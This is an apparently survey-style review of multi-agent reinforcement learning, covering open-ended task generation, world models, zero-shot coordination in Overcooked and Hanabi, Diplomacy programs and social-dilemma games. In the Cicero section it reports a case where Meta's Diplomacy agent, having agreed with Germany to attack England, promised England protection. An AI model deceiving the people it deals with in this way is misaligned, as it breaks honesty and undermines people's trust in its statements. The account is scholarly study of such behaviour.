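The original XLand agent had one attempt at each test task. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues trained a successor called AdA to improve over several attempts at a task (*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, 2023). They added rules that transform objects. For instance, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, a purple cube might replace them both. The system can hide these rules from the player, and some of them destroy objects the player needs, so the player has to experiment carefully.

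AdA gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets after each trial, but AdA keeps its memory. The network's parameters stay fixed during the test, so AdA can improve only by using what it remembers. This is called meta-reinforcement learning, because reinforcement learning over many tasks produces a policy that itself learns. In one test, AdA needed a black cube that did not yet exist. Combining one pair of objects would create it, but combining another pair would destroy the ingredients. AdA tried different combinations in the early trials. After it found the right pair, it collected those objects more and more directly.

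The researchers compared AdA with 100 people on 30 hand-designed tasks, after the people had practised on 23 others. Both improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's score rose at least as steeply as the human score, though some people reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. The comparison shows that AdA adapts to new XLand tasks about as quickly as people do, but after far more practice, having trained for 100 billion steps in worlds of this kind. People could solve some tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in AdA's training.

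Bauer and colleagues also changed parts of the system to see which ones mattered:

- **Curriculum.** Agents that trained on randomly chosen tasks did much worse than agents with a task filter. The best filter kept an archive of tasks on which the agent's forecasts of reward were still badly wrong in the last trial.
- **Number of tasks.** Training on a pool of 25 billion tasks produced better agents than training on 200 million, and the larger of two networks benefited more.
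- **Size and memory.** Larger networks and longer memories improved results, especially on the tasks where agents did worst. However, a network with 265 million parameters in its main part did worse than one with 23 million unless it first learned by imitating a smaller network.

### Co-players or the task generator?

The version of AdA that was compared with humans had trained without co-players, so fast adaptation in XLand does not require them. A large supply of well-chosen tasks can be enough.

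The evidence for the original XLand agent is less complete. Removing the task filter reduced its 10th-percentile score by about 65%, and removing the population of parallel agents reduced it by about 20%. Stooke and colleagues did not test a version without co-players, so their experiments do not show how much co-players contributed. Co-players must have contributed something, because an agent can hardly learn to hide without a seeker. But in the theory of autocurricula, co-players have a larger role because they create new situations that a learner would never have reached alone. In XLand, a program could supply such situations by recombining tiles, objects and predicates.

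Co-players matter more for how the agents behave. Bauer and colleagues trained a separate version of AdA on a mixture of solo tasks and two-player cooperative tasks, with past copies of itself as partners. On new cooperative tasks, two copies learned within a few trials to divide the work, for instance when they had to pass objects over a wall. They did far better than one copy with a partner that acted at random, but that is a weak baseline, and a copy of itself is the most familiar partner an agent can have.

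The original XLand agent also played a version of Chicken, a social dilemma named after the contest in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. As training progressed, the agent cooperated more often with a copy of itself, but it was more likely to dominate much less experienced versions. Stooke and colleagues suggest that cooperation may be harder with a less capable partner. The result is also consistent with the agent exploiting weaker players when it can, so training on a mixture of games may develop both cooperative and exploitative skill.

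### Algorithms that design the challenge

XLand generates tasks at random and then filters them. A generator can instead respond to what the agents have learned, as in POET, the obstacle-course system that Clune proposed as a model. Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, found that its agents solved courses that new agents could not learn, either by training on them directly or by training on a series of courses that led straight towards them.

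Transferring agents between courses was essential to this success. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) explains that the system tests every agent on every course, so an agent can learn a useful skill on a course that nobody would have thought to use as preparation. POET's agents never meet, so this is good evidence that skills can accumulate without competition.

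Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, object that POET wastes computation on courses it then discards, and that people have to choose its thresholds. Their method, PAIRED, uses a designer that learns. The designer might decide where to put the walls of a maze. Two other agents then try to reach the goal: the protagonist, which the researchers want to train, and the antagonist, which is on the designer's side. The designer's reward is the protagonist's regret,

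regret = U(antagonist) − U(protagonist),

where U is the reward that an agent earns in the maze. Suppose the designer can choose among three mazes with the following results:

| Maze | Antagonist's reward | Protagonist's reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

PAIRED's designer gets more reward for choosing the corridor, which is hard for the protagonist but clearly solvable, than for walling off the goal. A designer rewarded only for the protagonist's failure would wall off the goal, and the protagonist would learn nothing. When the protagonist also learns to score 0.8 in the corridor, the regret falls to zero and the designer has to find a new maze. In practice, both agents make several attempts, and the system calculates regret by subtracting the protagonist's average reward from the antagonist's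 best.

Protagonists trained with PAIRED did better in unfamiliar, hand-designed mazes than agents trained on random mazes or on mazes built by a purely hostile designer. Dennis and colleagues also prove that an ideal protagonist, which makes its largest possible regret as small as it can, will succeed in every solvable maze if some policy can do so and the rewards for success and failure are far enough apart.

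The practical method is weaker because the antagonist is also still learning. If neither agent can solve a maze, the measured regret is zero even if a solution exists, so the designer gets no reward for choosing that maze. Go agents trained by self-play have a similar weakness in handling rings of stones.

PAIRED is fully a multi-agent autocurriculum, because the challenges come from other learning agents. It also partly answers Clune's objection to self-play, since the designer agent changes the environment as well as the difficulty. But the designer can change only the features that the developers made adjustable, such as wall positions.

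### Worlds generated by neural networks

The developers of XLand, POET and PAIRED all specified in advance what their generators could build. A world model is a neural network that learns to predict how a world will change in response to actions, so it can serve as a simulator. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a world model that creates worlds from text descriptions and keeps them consistent for several minutes. Ball and Spencer write in *Genie 3* that the model makes possible an "unlimited curriculum" for training agents, and they consider world models a key step towards general AI. Its successor, Genie 4, opened to subscribers on 18 November 2026 with real-time audio and editing (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

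Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduced an agent that follows instructions in 3D games and talks to the player. According to InfoQ (2025), it began as a pretrained Gemini model and learned from examples to respond with keyboard and mouse actions. The technical paper, also called *SIMA 2* (2025), describes how the agent then practised in city scenes generated by Genie 3, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. A model based on Gemini scored its attempts, and the agent trained on the results. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised.

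This is transfer between places that look quite different, and the agent achieved it by learning from its own experience. But SIMA 2 started with Gemini's knowledge, whereas the XLand agents had to learn from scratch how to interpret what they saw and how to move. Julian Togelius of New York University called SIMA 2 an interesting result and noted that earlier attempts to train one system to play several games had not succeeded, according to a summary on the university's site, *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

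This training loop had no co-players. One model generated the worlds and another scored the agent's attempts. Genie 3 did not adapt the challenge to the agent either. According to a Google statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Google's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training*, the model has no information about the agent's goal and only simulates the effects of the agent's actions. Genie 3 can therefore supply an enormous number of worlds, but something else has to choose the tasks, and AdA did much worse when its tasks were chosen at random.

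A world model can also replace practice in an existing game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) describes Dreamer 4, which learned a model of Minecraft from recorded data and practised inside that model. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which require a long series of steps, without practising in the game itself. Its skills transferred from the model to the real game. This kind of transfer is useful where real practice is slow or dangerous, but it is much narrower than transfer to a new game.

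## Overcooked, Hanabi and Diplomacy: working with unfamiliar partners

So far, agents have mostly cooperated with copies of themselves. Zero-shot coordination is the strictest test of whether they can also work with unfamiliar partners. It requires agents that have never interacted to work together immediately, without agreeing on anything beforehand.

### The convention problem

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass each other if both keep left or if both keep right. Each rule is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if both partners follow it. Suppose a task has k such conventions and each agent settles on one at random during training. Two separately trained agents will then match with probability 1/k, even though each scores perfectly with its own copy. If the task requires five independent choices between two conventions, two such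 agents will match on all five only once in 32 times.

Self-play does little to solve this problem. In Go, one side's progress makes the other side's task harder. But in a purely cooperative game, two copies of an agent that have found a good convention have no reason to try another, so they stop generating new experience, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. The claim that agents learning together keep setting each other new tasks is therefore much weaker for cooperation than for competition.

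Overestimating a partner can also make an agent fail completely, whereas overestimating an opponent does it little harm. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small games. In the competitive game, an agent that expects perfect play chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, but it gets 7 because its opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses a move that should earn both players 8 points, but its partner makes a mistake and they each get 1, the worst result in the game.

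### Overcooked: training with a model of human play

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, then dish it up and deliver it, which earns both players 20 points. The five kitchen layouts pose different problems. In one, the cooks keep getting in each other's way. In another, a counter separates them and neither can make a soup alone.

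The researchers trained some agents by self-play and others in a population of three. They also recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen and used half of them to train a network to imitate human play. A third kind of agent began with self-play and then gradually switched to practising with this imitator. The researchers trained a second imitator on the other half of the games and used it as a simulated human in the tests.

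Self-play agents scored extremely well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the simulated human they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people. Agents trained with a human model did much better, although the model was crude and sometimes got stuck walking into things.

The team then had 60 people each play all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the self-play agents' habits. The researchers excluded participants who had mainly got in the agent's way, apparently to see what it would do. With their games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance.

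In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents would only go round in one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only one and waited beside it while their human partners filled the other. The agents trained with the human model used both pots and could either lead or follow.

However, the imitator was less predictable than a self-play partner, so it may have helped by exposing the agent to more varied situations, whether or not it resembled a human. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, but suggested that self-play might work better if a single agent had to learn many kitchens. Later work tested the effects of varying both the partners' behaviour and the kitchens.

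### Hanabi: removing arbitrary conventions

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. Players try to build five stacks, one of each colour, with cards numbered 1 to 5 in order, for a maximum of 25 points. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint about the colours or numbers in a partner's hand. Hints are scarce, so skilled players use conventions to convey more than a hint's literal content, but these can mislead a partner who has learned different ones. For example, one self-play agent hinted a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, while a separately trained agent took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

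*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) explains its solution with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull a lever and score 1 point if they choose the same one. They can only guess, so they score 0.1 points on average. Now suppose one lever is worth only 0.9 points. Self-play agents learn to pull one of the other nine, but separately trained agents will usually choose different ones, and guessing among nine scores only 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the best choice for strangers because it is the only one they can both identify.

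Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest score J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises the average of

J(π¹, φ(π²)),

where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours, which can be done in 120 ways. During training, one agent's red might be the other's blue. A rule such as "a red hint means discard" now fails, because the partner sees a hint of a different colour. The agents have to find strategies that work under every relabelling.

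The team tested the method by training twelve agents with each of four versions of the algorithm, varying the network design and random starting point. The table gives average scores out of 25. In the "card prediction" versions, the agents also learned to predict whether each card in their own hand was safe to play or discard.

| Training method | Score with its own copy | Score with separately trained agents |
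|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores in the first column are nearly identical, so a test with copies would have missed the problem entirely.

Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all three lives, which ends the game early, in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. This is encouraging, though the sample was small. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point, so success with separately trained agents does not guarantee success with people.

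Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. One agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that works the same way however the colours are relabelled. The designer also has to tell the algorithm which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and finding them automatically is computationally hard. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn both these relabellings and other kinds of equivalence.

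In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) train agents in levels, without relying on symmetries. The levels start from a very simple player, and each learns to respond to the one below. Hu and colleagues had tried this idea and found that it worked badly with unfamiliar partners. By training all the levels at once, Cui and colleagues achieved competitive results, including with a program that imitates human play.

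Researchers now test language-model agents on the same problem. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses Hanabi and a miniature version altered to have two equally good conventions and a safe fallback like the 0.9 lever.

### Fictitious Co-Play: practising with many partners

Another approach is to train an agent with partners who follow different conventions. Strouse, McKee and colleagues introduced a version called Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They first trained 32 Overcooked agents separately by self-play, so that the agents could settle on different conventions. They saved a copy of each agent at the start of training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners with a range of habits and skill levels. They then trained a new agent to play as well as possible with all of them.

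The partners were frozen, so the new agent had to adapt to them. AlphaStar's league used frozen past versions of agents as opponents, but here they represent less skilled partners.

Training with these unskilled partners was essential. Teams made up of the full version of the agent and a simulated human delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with fully trained partners. With a partner that acted at random, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent that has practised only with experts does not learn to compensate for a partner who makes mistakes.

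In a study with 114 people, teams made more deliveries when the agent was trained with Fictitious Co-Play than when it was trained through self-play, as part of a population trained together, or with a model of human play. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. It moved around the kitchen more than the other agents, which suggests that it got stuck behind people less often, and it used the two pots almost equally, as people did.

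An agent can therefore learn to work with people in this game without having seen human play. But the comparison doesn't show that human data are useless, because the competing human model learned from very little data, only half of the five games recorded for each kitchen. Strouse and colleagues also warn that a more complicated game might require an unrealistically large set of partners.

Self-play partners are also all trained to maximise the same reward, whereas people may want something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in a kitchen where onion soup is the most efficient dish. A person who dislikes onions might make tomato soup instead. A Fictitious Co-Play agent whose training partners all cooked onion soup will spoil this plan, because it never trained with a partner that made a less efficient dish.

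### Varying the kitchen

Jha and colleagues kept the partner fixed and varied the environment. They trained a single agent by self-play in kitchens drawn from a generator that can produce more than 10¹⁷ solvable layouts, and excluded the five standard layouts. Their method, which they call cross-environment cooperation, resembles the experiment Carroll and colleagues had proposed six years earlier.

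In the standard kitchens, these agents worked better with separately trained partners than agents trained in those kitchens did. In 100 new kitchens, Fictitious Co-Play scored zero. This is probably because an agent trained in one kitchen learns something like "go to the third square from the left", while an agent trained in many has to learn what cooking and delivering involve. Those more general habits are also easier for an unfamiliar partner to work with.

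Eighty people then played with the agents in the two hardest standard kitchens. Cross-environment agents scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents, although they had never trained in these kitchens. They scored lower than agents trained with E3T, a form of self-play that adds random actions to the partner's behaviour and teaches the agent to predict the partner's actions. Yet people rated the cross-environment agents as more adaptable and less frustrating than the E3T agents, and collided with them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that the cross-environment agents had learned a general norm of getting out of the way. This can lower the score when the human is following a poor plan, so the score and the ratings measure partly different things.

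The result strengthens the case for generality, because practice across many environments also improved performance with new partners. But a generator produced the new environments, as in XLand, and the agent still practiced with a copy of itself.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which training in varied environments is not enough to prepare agents for new partners. Two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. Agents that had practised with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but did much worse with new partners. As in the lever game, separately trained agents can settle on different rules for which option to choose, and varying the goal positions does not give them a shared rule.

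The team therefore varied both partners and environments. They trained six self-play agents across many kitchens and saved early, middle and late versions of each. They then trained a new agent with these partners, again across many kitchens. The new agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires anticipating the partner's actions to some extent. In the goal task, it scored about twice as much as the cross-environment agents when both the partner and the goal positions were new. In Overcooked, 73 people scored higher with it than with five other kinds of agent and rated it the most adaptable. The five did not include E3T, which had outscored cross-environment agents when playing with people, so it remains unclear whether the new method would beat E3T.

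### Why Capture the Flag looked easier

An earlier result seemed to show that agents trained only with each other can work well with people. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each team tries to carry the other's flag back to its own base. The agents received only the screen image and the game's points. In a tournament on unfamiliar maps, they had a higher win rate than strong human players, both as opponents and as teammates. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two agents.

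Several features of the training probably helped. A population of 30 agents learned at the same time, and each game drew teammates and opponents of similar skill from it. Each game also used a newly generated map. An agent therefore could not rely on one partner's habits or one route to the flag.

Having an opposing team may matter as much as training in a population. Strouse and colleagues note that training a population together works in competitive team games but not when all the players share a goal. Agents with a common reward benefit from playing the same way, so they converge on the same conventions. Opponents may punish predictable habits, which gives agents some reason to keep changing. Fictitious Co-Play avoids the convergence by training its partners separately.

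The game may also require little coordination. Carroll and colleagues argue that the agents' success with human teammates could come from individual ability. The agents reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for humans, and hit with 80% of their tags, compared with 48%, which would make them useful on any team. When Jaderberg and colleagues reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level, the agents still won more often than humans, so aim was not their only advantage. But the remaining advantage could have come from other individual skills, such as navigating the map, rather than from teamwork.

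Mixed teams of one human and one agent beat teams of two agents in only 5% of games, while teams of two humans never did. Jaderberg and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents cooperated with unfamiliar teammates. However, a strong agent that ignored its human partner might also win occasionally. The result shows that unfamiliar partners did not disrupt these agents the way they disrupted the Overcooked agents, but it does not show that the agents coordinated well with them.

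### Diplomacy: when self-play finds the wrong equilibrium

Diplomacy combines the convention problem with conflicting interests. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu et al., 2019) describes the game as a mix of "teamwork and betrayal". Players write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time. One army can support another player's attack, but only if the support order exactly matches the attack. Two allies who would both benefit from a joint attack will fail if each expects the other to lead it. In the "no-press" version, players cannot exchange messages and have to infer each other's intentions from their moves.

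In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program, DORA, entirely by self-play. A player can have more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders in a turn, so DORA's network generates a small set of promising ones. The program calculates an approximate equilibrium among them, then searches for better orders by changing those of a few neighbouring units.

DORA first learned a two-player version, France against Austria. It won 87% of 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a correction for luck. Two-player Diplomacy is zero-sum, so it doesn't matter which equilibrium the program finds. But a program trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of their games, much as the attackers did against KataGo.

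With seven players, it matters a great deal which equilibrium the agents play. The researchers tested DORA with bots based on human games, including one called SearchBot. Each row of the table gives the average score of one agent playing with six copies of another. If all seven played equally well, each would average 14.3%.

| Single agent | Six other players | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
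| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Self-play that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Self-play that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Any outsider among six DORAs did terribly, so DORA was not simply weak. Each training run produced its own way of playing, and an agent from one run was an outsider among agents from the other. The program that started from human games did well among human-like bots and badly among DORAs, so its success depended on sharing the other players' expectations as well as on skill. These tests used bots, so they are indirect evidence about human players, but they explain why more self-play would not have solved the problem.

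Starting from human games was not enough either, because continued self-play gradually moved an agent away from human conventions. A year later, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, therefore kept human play as an anchor throughout training. Their algorithm maximises

u(π) − λ D(π‖τ),

where u is the expected score of policy π, τ is a policy that imitates people, and D measures how far π departs from τ. A large λ keeps the agent close to human play, and a small one lets it pursue a higher score. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B is worth 0.6 points and A only 0.5. With λ = 1, the best policy still chooses A about 78% of the time. With λ = 0.1, it chooses A about 60% of the time, and with λ = 0.01 it almost always chooses B.

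The program, called Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of λ values, many of them high, but uses a low λ for its own play. It therefore predicts human-like moves from the others and searches for a strong response to them.

Two versions of Diplodocus entered a 200-game tournament with 62 people, always as the only bot among six humans. They had the two highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. Human games mainly helped the StarCraft agents find good strategies, but in Diplomacy an agent also learns from them which of many workable strategies its partners will expect. Bakhtin and colleagues emphasise that an agent could not learn this from self-play, even with unlimited computation.

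### Cicero and the question of honesty

Meta's next program, Cicero, played the full game, in which players negotiate in private messages. It needed human data because agents that invented a language during self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Meta's Diplomacy team, describes how Cicero used human games for both negotiation and planning. A language model pretrained on internet text learned to negotiate from the messages in about 40,000 online games. A separate planning system, which like Diplodocus was anchored to human play, predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversation. It then chose Cicero's moves, and the language model wrote messages to fit them. In 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one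 game.

Meta's researchers said they designed Cicero to be largely honest, since its messages were meant to reflect the moves it was planning at the time. Park, Goldstein and colleagues disputed this in *AI Deception* (2024), citing a game in which Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a move against England and then promised to protect England. Cicero could break a promise without having lied if its plans changed afterwards, but in this game it had already agreed to the attack when it made the promise.

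## Gathering, Wolfpack and shared resources: when learners cooperate and when they exploit

Cicero learned about alliances and betrayal largely from human games. Agents that learn a mixed-motive game purely from their own rewards have to discover cooperation and exploitation themselves. Whether they learn to cooperate or exploit depends on the game, the learning rule and their co-players in training.

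In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates by picking one of two options, but a fishing crew that wants to preserve a lake's stock has to learn where to fish, how much to take and what to do about crews that take more. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced games for studying this kind of problem, in which players cooperate or defect through long series of small actions. In these games, cooperation is a property of a whole policy, and a policy can be more or less cooperative.

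The definition uses four payoffs. R is what each player earns if both cooperate, and P is what each earns if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns T and the cooperator earns S. A game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players also have at least one of two reasons to defect. One is greed (T > R), where exploiting a cooperator earns more than cooperating with them. The other is fear (P > S), where cooperating with a defector earns less than defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who hunts it while the other goes after a hare gets nothing.

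### Apples and wolves

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a small grid. Each apple is worth 1 point and grows back after a set time. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice disappears from the game for a while. A hit earns nothing, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both are there.

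The agents learned separately, each treating the other as part of its surroundings. After 40 million steps of Gathering, they fired more often when apples were scarcer or when a hit removed the rival for longer. In Wolfpack, the wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could stand further apart and still share it. Some pairs met first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

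Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents and left the games alone:

| Change to the agents | Defection in Gathering | Defection in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| More weight on future rewards | More | More |
| More stored experience to learn from | Less | Less |
| Larger neural network | More | Less |

The effect of network size reverses between the two games because defection is harder to learn in Gathering and cooperation is harder to learn in Wolfpack. An aggressive player in Gathering has to aim at a moving rival, while a peaceful one can almost ignore it. Cooperating in Wolfpack requires coordination with a partner that a lone wolf can ignore. In each game, the larger network was better at learning the behaviour that depends on what the other player is doing.

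More patient agents defected more in Gathering because firing takes time now and the extra apples come later. But when apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, even patient agents did not learn to attack.

These results come from two small games and two network sizes, so they do not establish a general law about larger networks. They are evidence against any simple rule that more capable learners become more cooperative or more aggressive. The payoffs alone would not have been enough to predict the difference between the games, because both contain versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

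### The dilemma of who keeps order

An institution such as a rule with penalties can resolve a social dilemma, but it needs upkeep. In their 2019 paper on autocurricula, Leibo and colleagues treat this upkeep as a new dilemma, the second-order free-rider problem, because each member would rather leave the work to others. A further institution might solve that problem and create another dilemma. If the sequence continues, cooperation can supply new tasks much as an opponent does in Go.

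Suppose five herders share a pasture. An extra animal is worth 1 to its owner but uses up grass worth 2 to the group, or 0.4 to each herder. The owner gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so each herder is tempted to add one. If all five do, each ends up with 1 − (5 × 0.4) = −1.

The herders agree to ban extra animals, and anyone can enforce the ban. A herder who stops one animal gives up 0.5 and avoids a loss of 0.4, ending up 0.1 worse off. The three other herders who kept to the ban each avoid a loss of 0.4 and give up nothing. The animal's owner loses 0.6, so the group gains 0.5 in total, but no herder gains by enforcing the ban.

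They could share the cost by paying 0.1 each into a fund. Every herder who keeps the rule would then be 0.3 better off than if the animal had stayed. But a herder who refuses to pay saves 0.1 and still benefits from the protected pasture, so somebody has to collect the money.

Leibo and colleagues call this the "no-free lunch" property of social dilemmas, and they defend it against three proposed ways out:

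- **Punishing may be cheaper than cooperating.** They accept that this can be true where rule-breaking is easy to see, as it often is with farmland. They reply that monitoring many other shared resources is expensive.
- **Many people can punish together, so that no one bears the whole cost.** They reply that coordination has a cost too. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described communities that invest in complicated and fairly expensive arrangements to share out the work and make penalties legitimate.
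- **People who shirk one duty can lose their reputation, and with it other people's help elsewhere.** They reply that somebody must then keep reputations accurate, while cheats have a new reason to inflate their own.

The replies show that cooperation usually has to be maintained, but the autocurriculum argument requires more than that. If stopping an animal reduces the enforcer's reward by 0.3 instead of 0.5, the enforcer has a net gain of 0.1 even when acting alone. Each herder would still prefer someone else to do it, but now has a reason to act if they expect that nobody else will. Enforcement also takes less from the enforcer's reward if the threat works, because the enforcer then only has to keep watch.

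Each new dilemma may also be smaller than the last. In the example, a herder gains 0.6 by adding an animal but only 0.1 by not paying into the fund. If the gains keep shrinking, they might soon stop mattering to anyone. The 2019 paper suggests instead that the challenges may grow steadily in scope and complexity, but its replies do not show that they will. Its open questions include whether the property can be formalised and which experiments could confirm or refute it.

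### Guilt, envy and fines

The closest thing to an experiment on policing came from some of the same researchers a year earlier. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) built two five-player games in which selfishness brings immediate rewards but does damage later. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field only if some player leaves the field to clear waste from the water supply. At the start there is too much waste for any apples to grow. Players in both games can fine each other, which takes 1 point from the punisher and 50 from the target.

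Ordinary reinforcement learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game. The researchers therefore added a model of fairness from behavioural economics to the agents' rewards. Agent i, one of N agents, learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its reward from the game, each sum runs over the other agents j, and e is a running total of an agent's rewards in which older rewards count for less. The α term penalises an agent for having less than others and the β term for having more. Hughes and colleagues compare these to envy and guilt.

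The strongest results used α = 5 for envy and β = 0.05 for guilt. Suppose one agent has a running total of 10 and the other four have 6 each. An envious agent with 6 loses 5/4 × 4 = 5 points. A guilty agent with 10 loses 0.05/4 × 16 = 0.2 points.

Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste and the group collected many apples. A guilty agent is penalized for having more than others, and it can reduce this penalty by cleaning, which produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, because fining an agent does not make cleaning more attractive to it.

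Envy worked better in Harvest, where the agents have to limit how many apples they take. One envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined the agents that took too much. Delaying the fairness penalties removed the benefits in both games. The penalties seem to help by punishing greed immediately, long before the apples run out.

The 2019 paper describes this policing as a hint of an emergent institution and also cites earlier work on shared resources by Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. The envious agent accepted the loss that came with enforcement, which no herder in the example would do, but it did so because the designers had given it a dislike of falling behind. They had also supplied the means of punishment. No further dilemma over maintaining the policing appeared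 in the results, so Harvest shows only the first step of the proposed sequence.

Hughes and colleagues report that the group also lost huge amounts to fines from policing, as people do in similar laboratory games. In a separate two-player test, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, although they gained nothing by it. Guilty agents were easy to exploit, and they sustained cooperation only when most of the group was guilty too.

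### Learning that takes the other learner into account

Another approach changes the learning rule instead of the rewards. An ordinary learner improves its policy as if the co-player's current policy were fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a rule called LOLA that accounts for the co-player's next learning step.

Let θ¹ and θ² be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V¹ and V² be their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent changes θ¹ to increase

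V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²).

Here Δθ² is the step that agent 2 would take if it were an ordinary learner with step size η, and ∇₂V² is the direction in which changing θ² raises agent 2's reward fastest. Since this direction depends on θ¹, agent 1 can influence what agent 2 learns. For example, if agent 1 punishes defection and rewards cooperation, agent 2's next step will tend towards cooperation. Unlike ordinary learning, LOLA includes this effect in agent 1's update.

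Pairs of LOLA agents and pairs of ordinary learners played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player scores −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 0 and the cooperator −3. A tit-for-tat player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. LOLA agents learned this strategy with a probability of 81%, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. The LOLA pairs averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and the ordinary pairs averaged −1.98.

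A separate set of runs paired different kinds of learner:

| Pair | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

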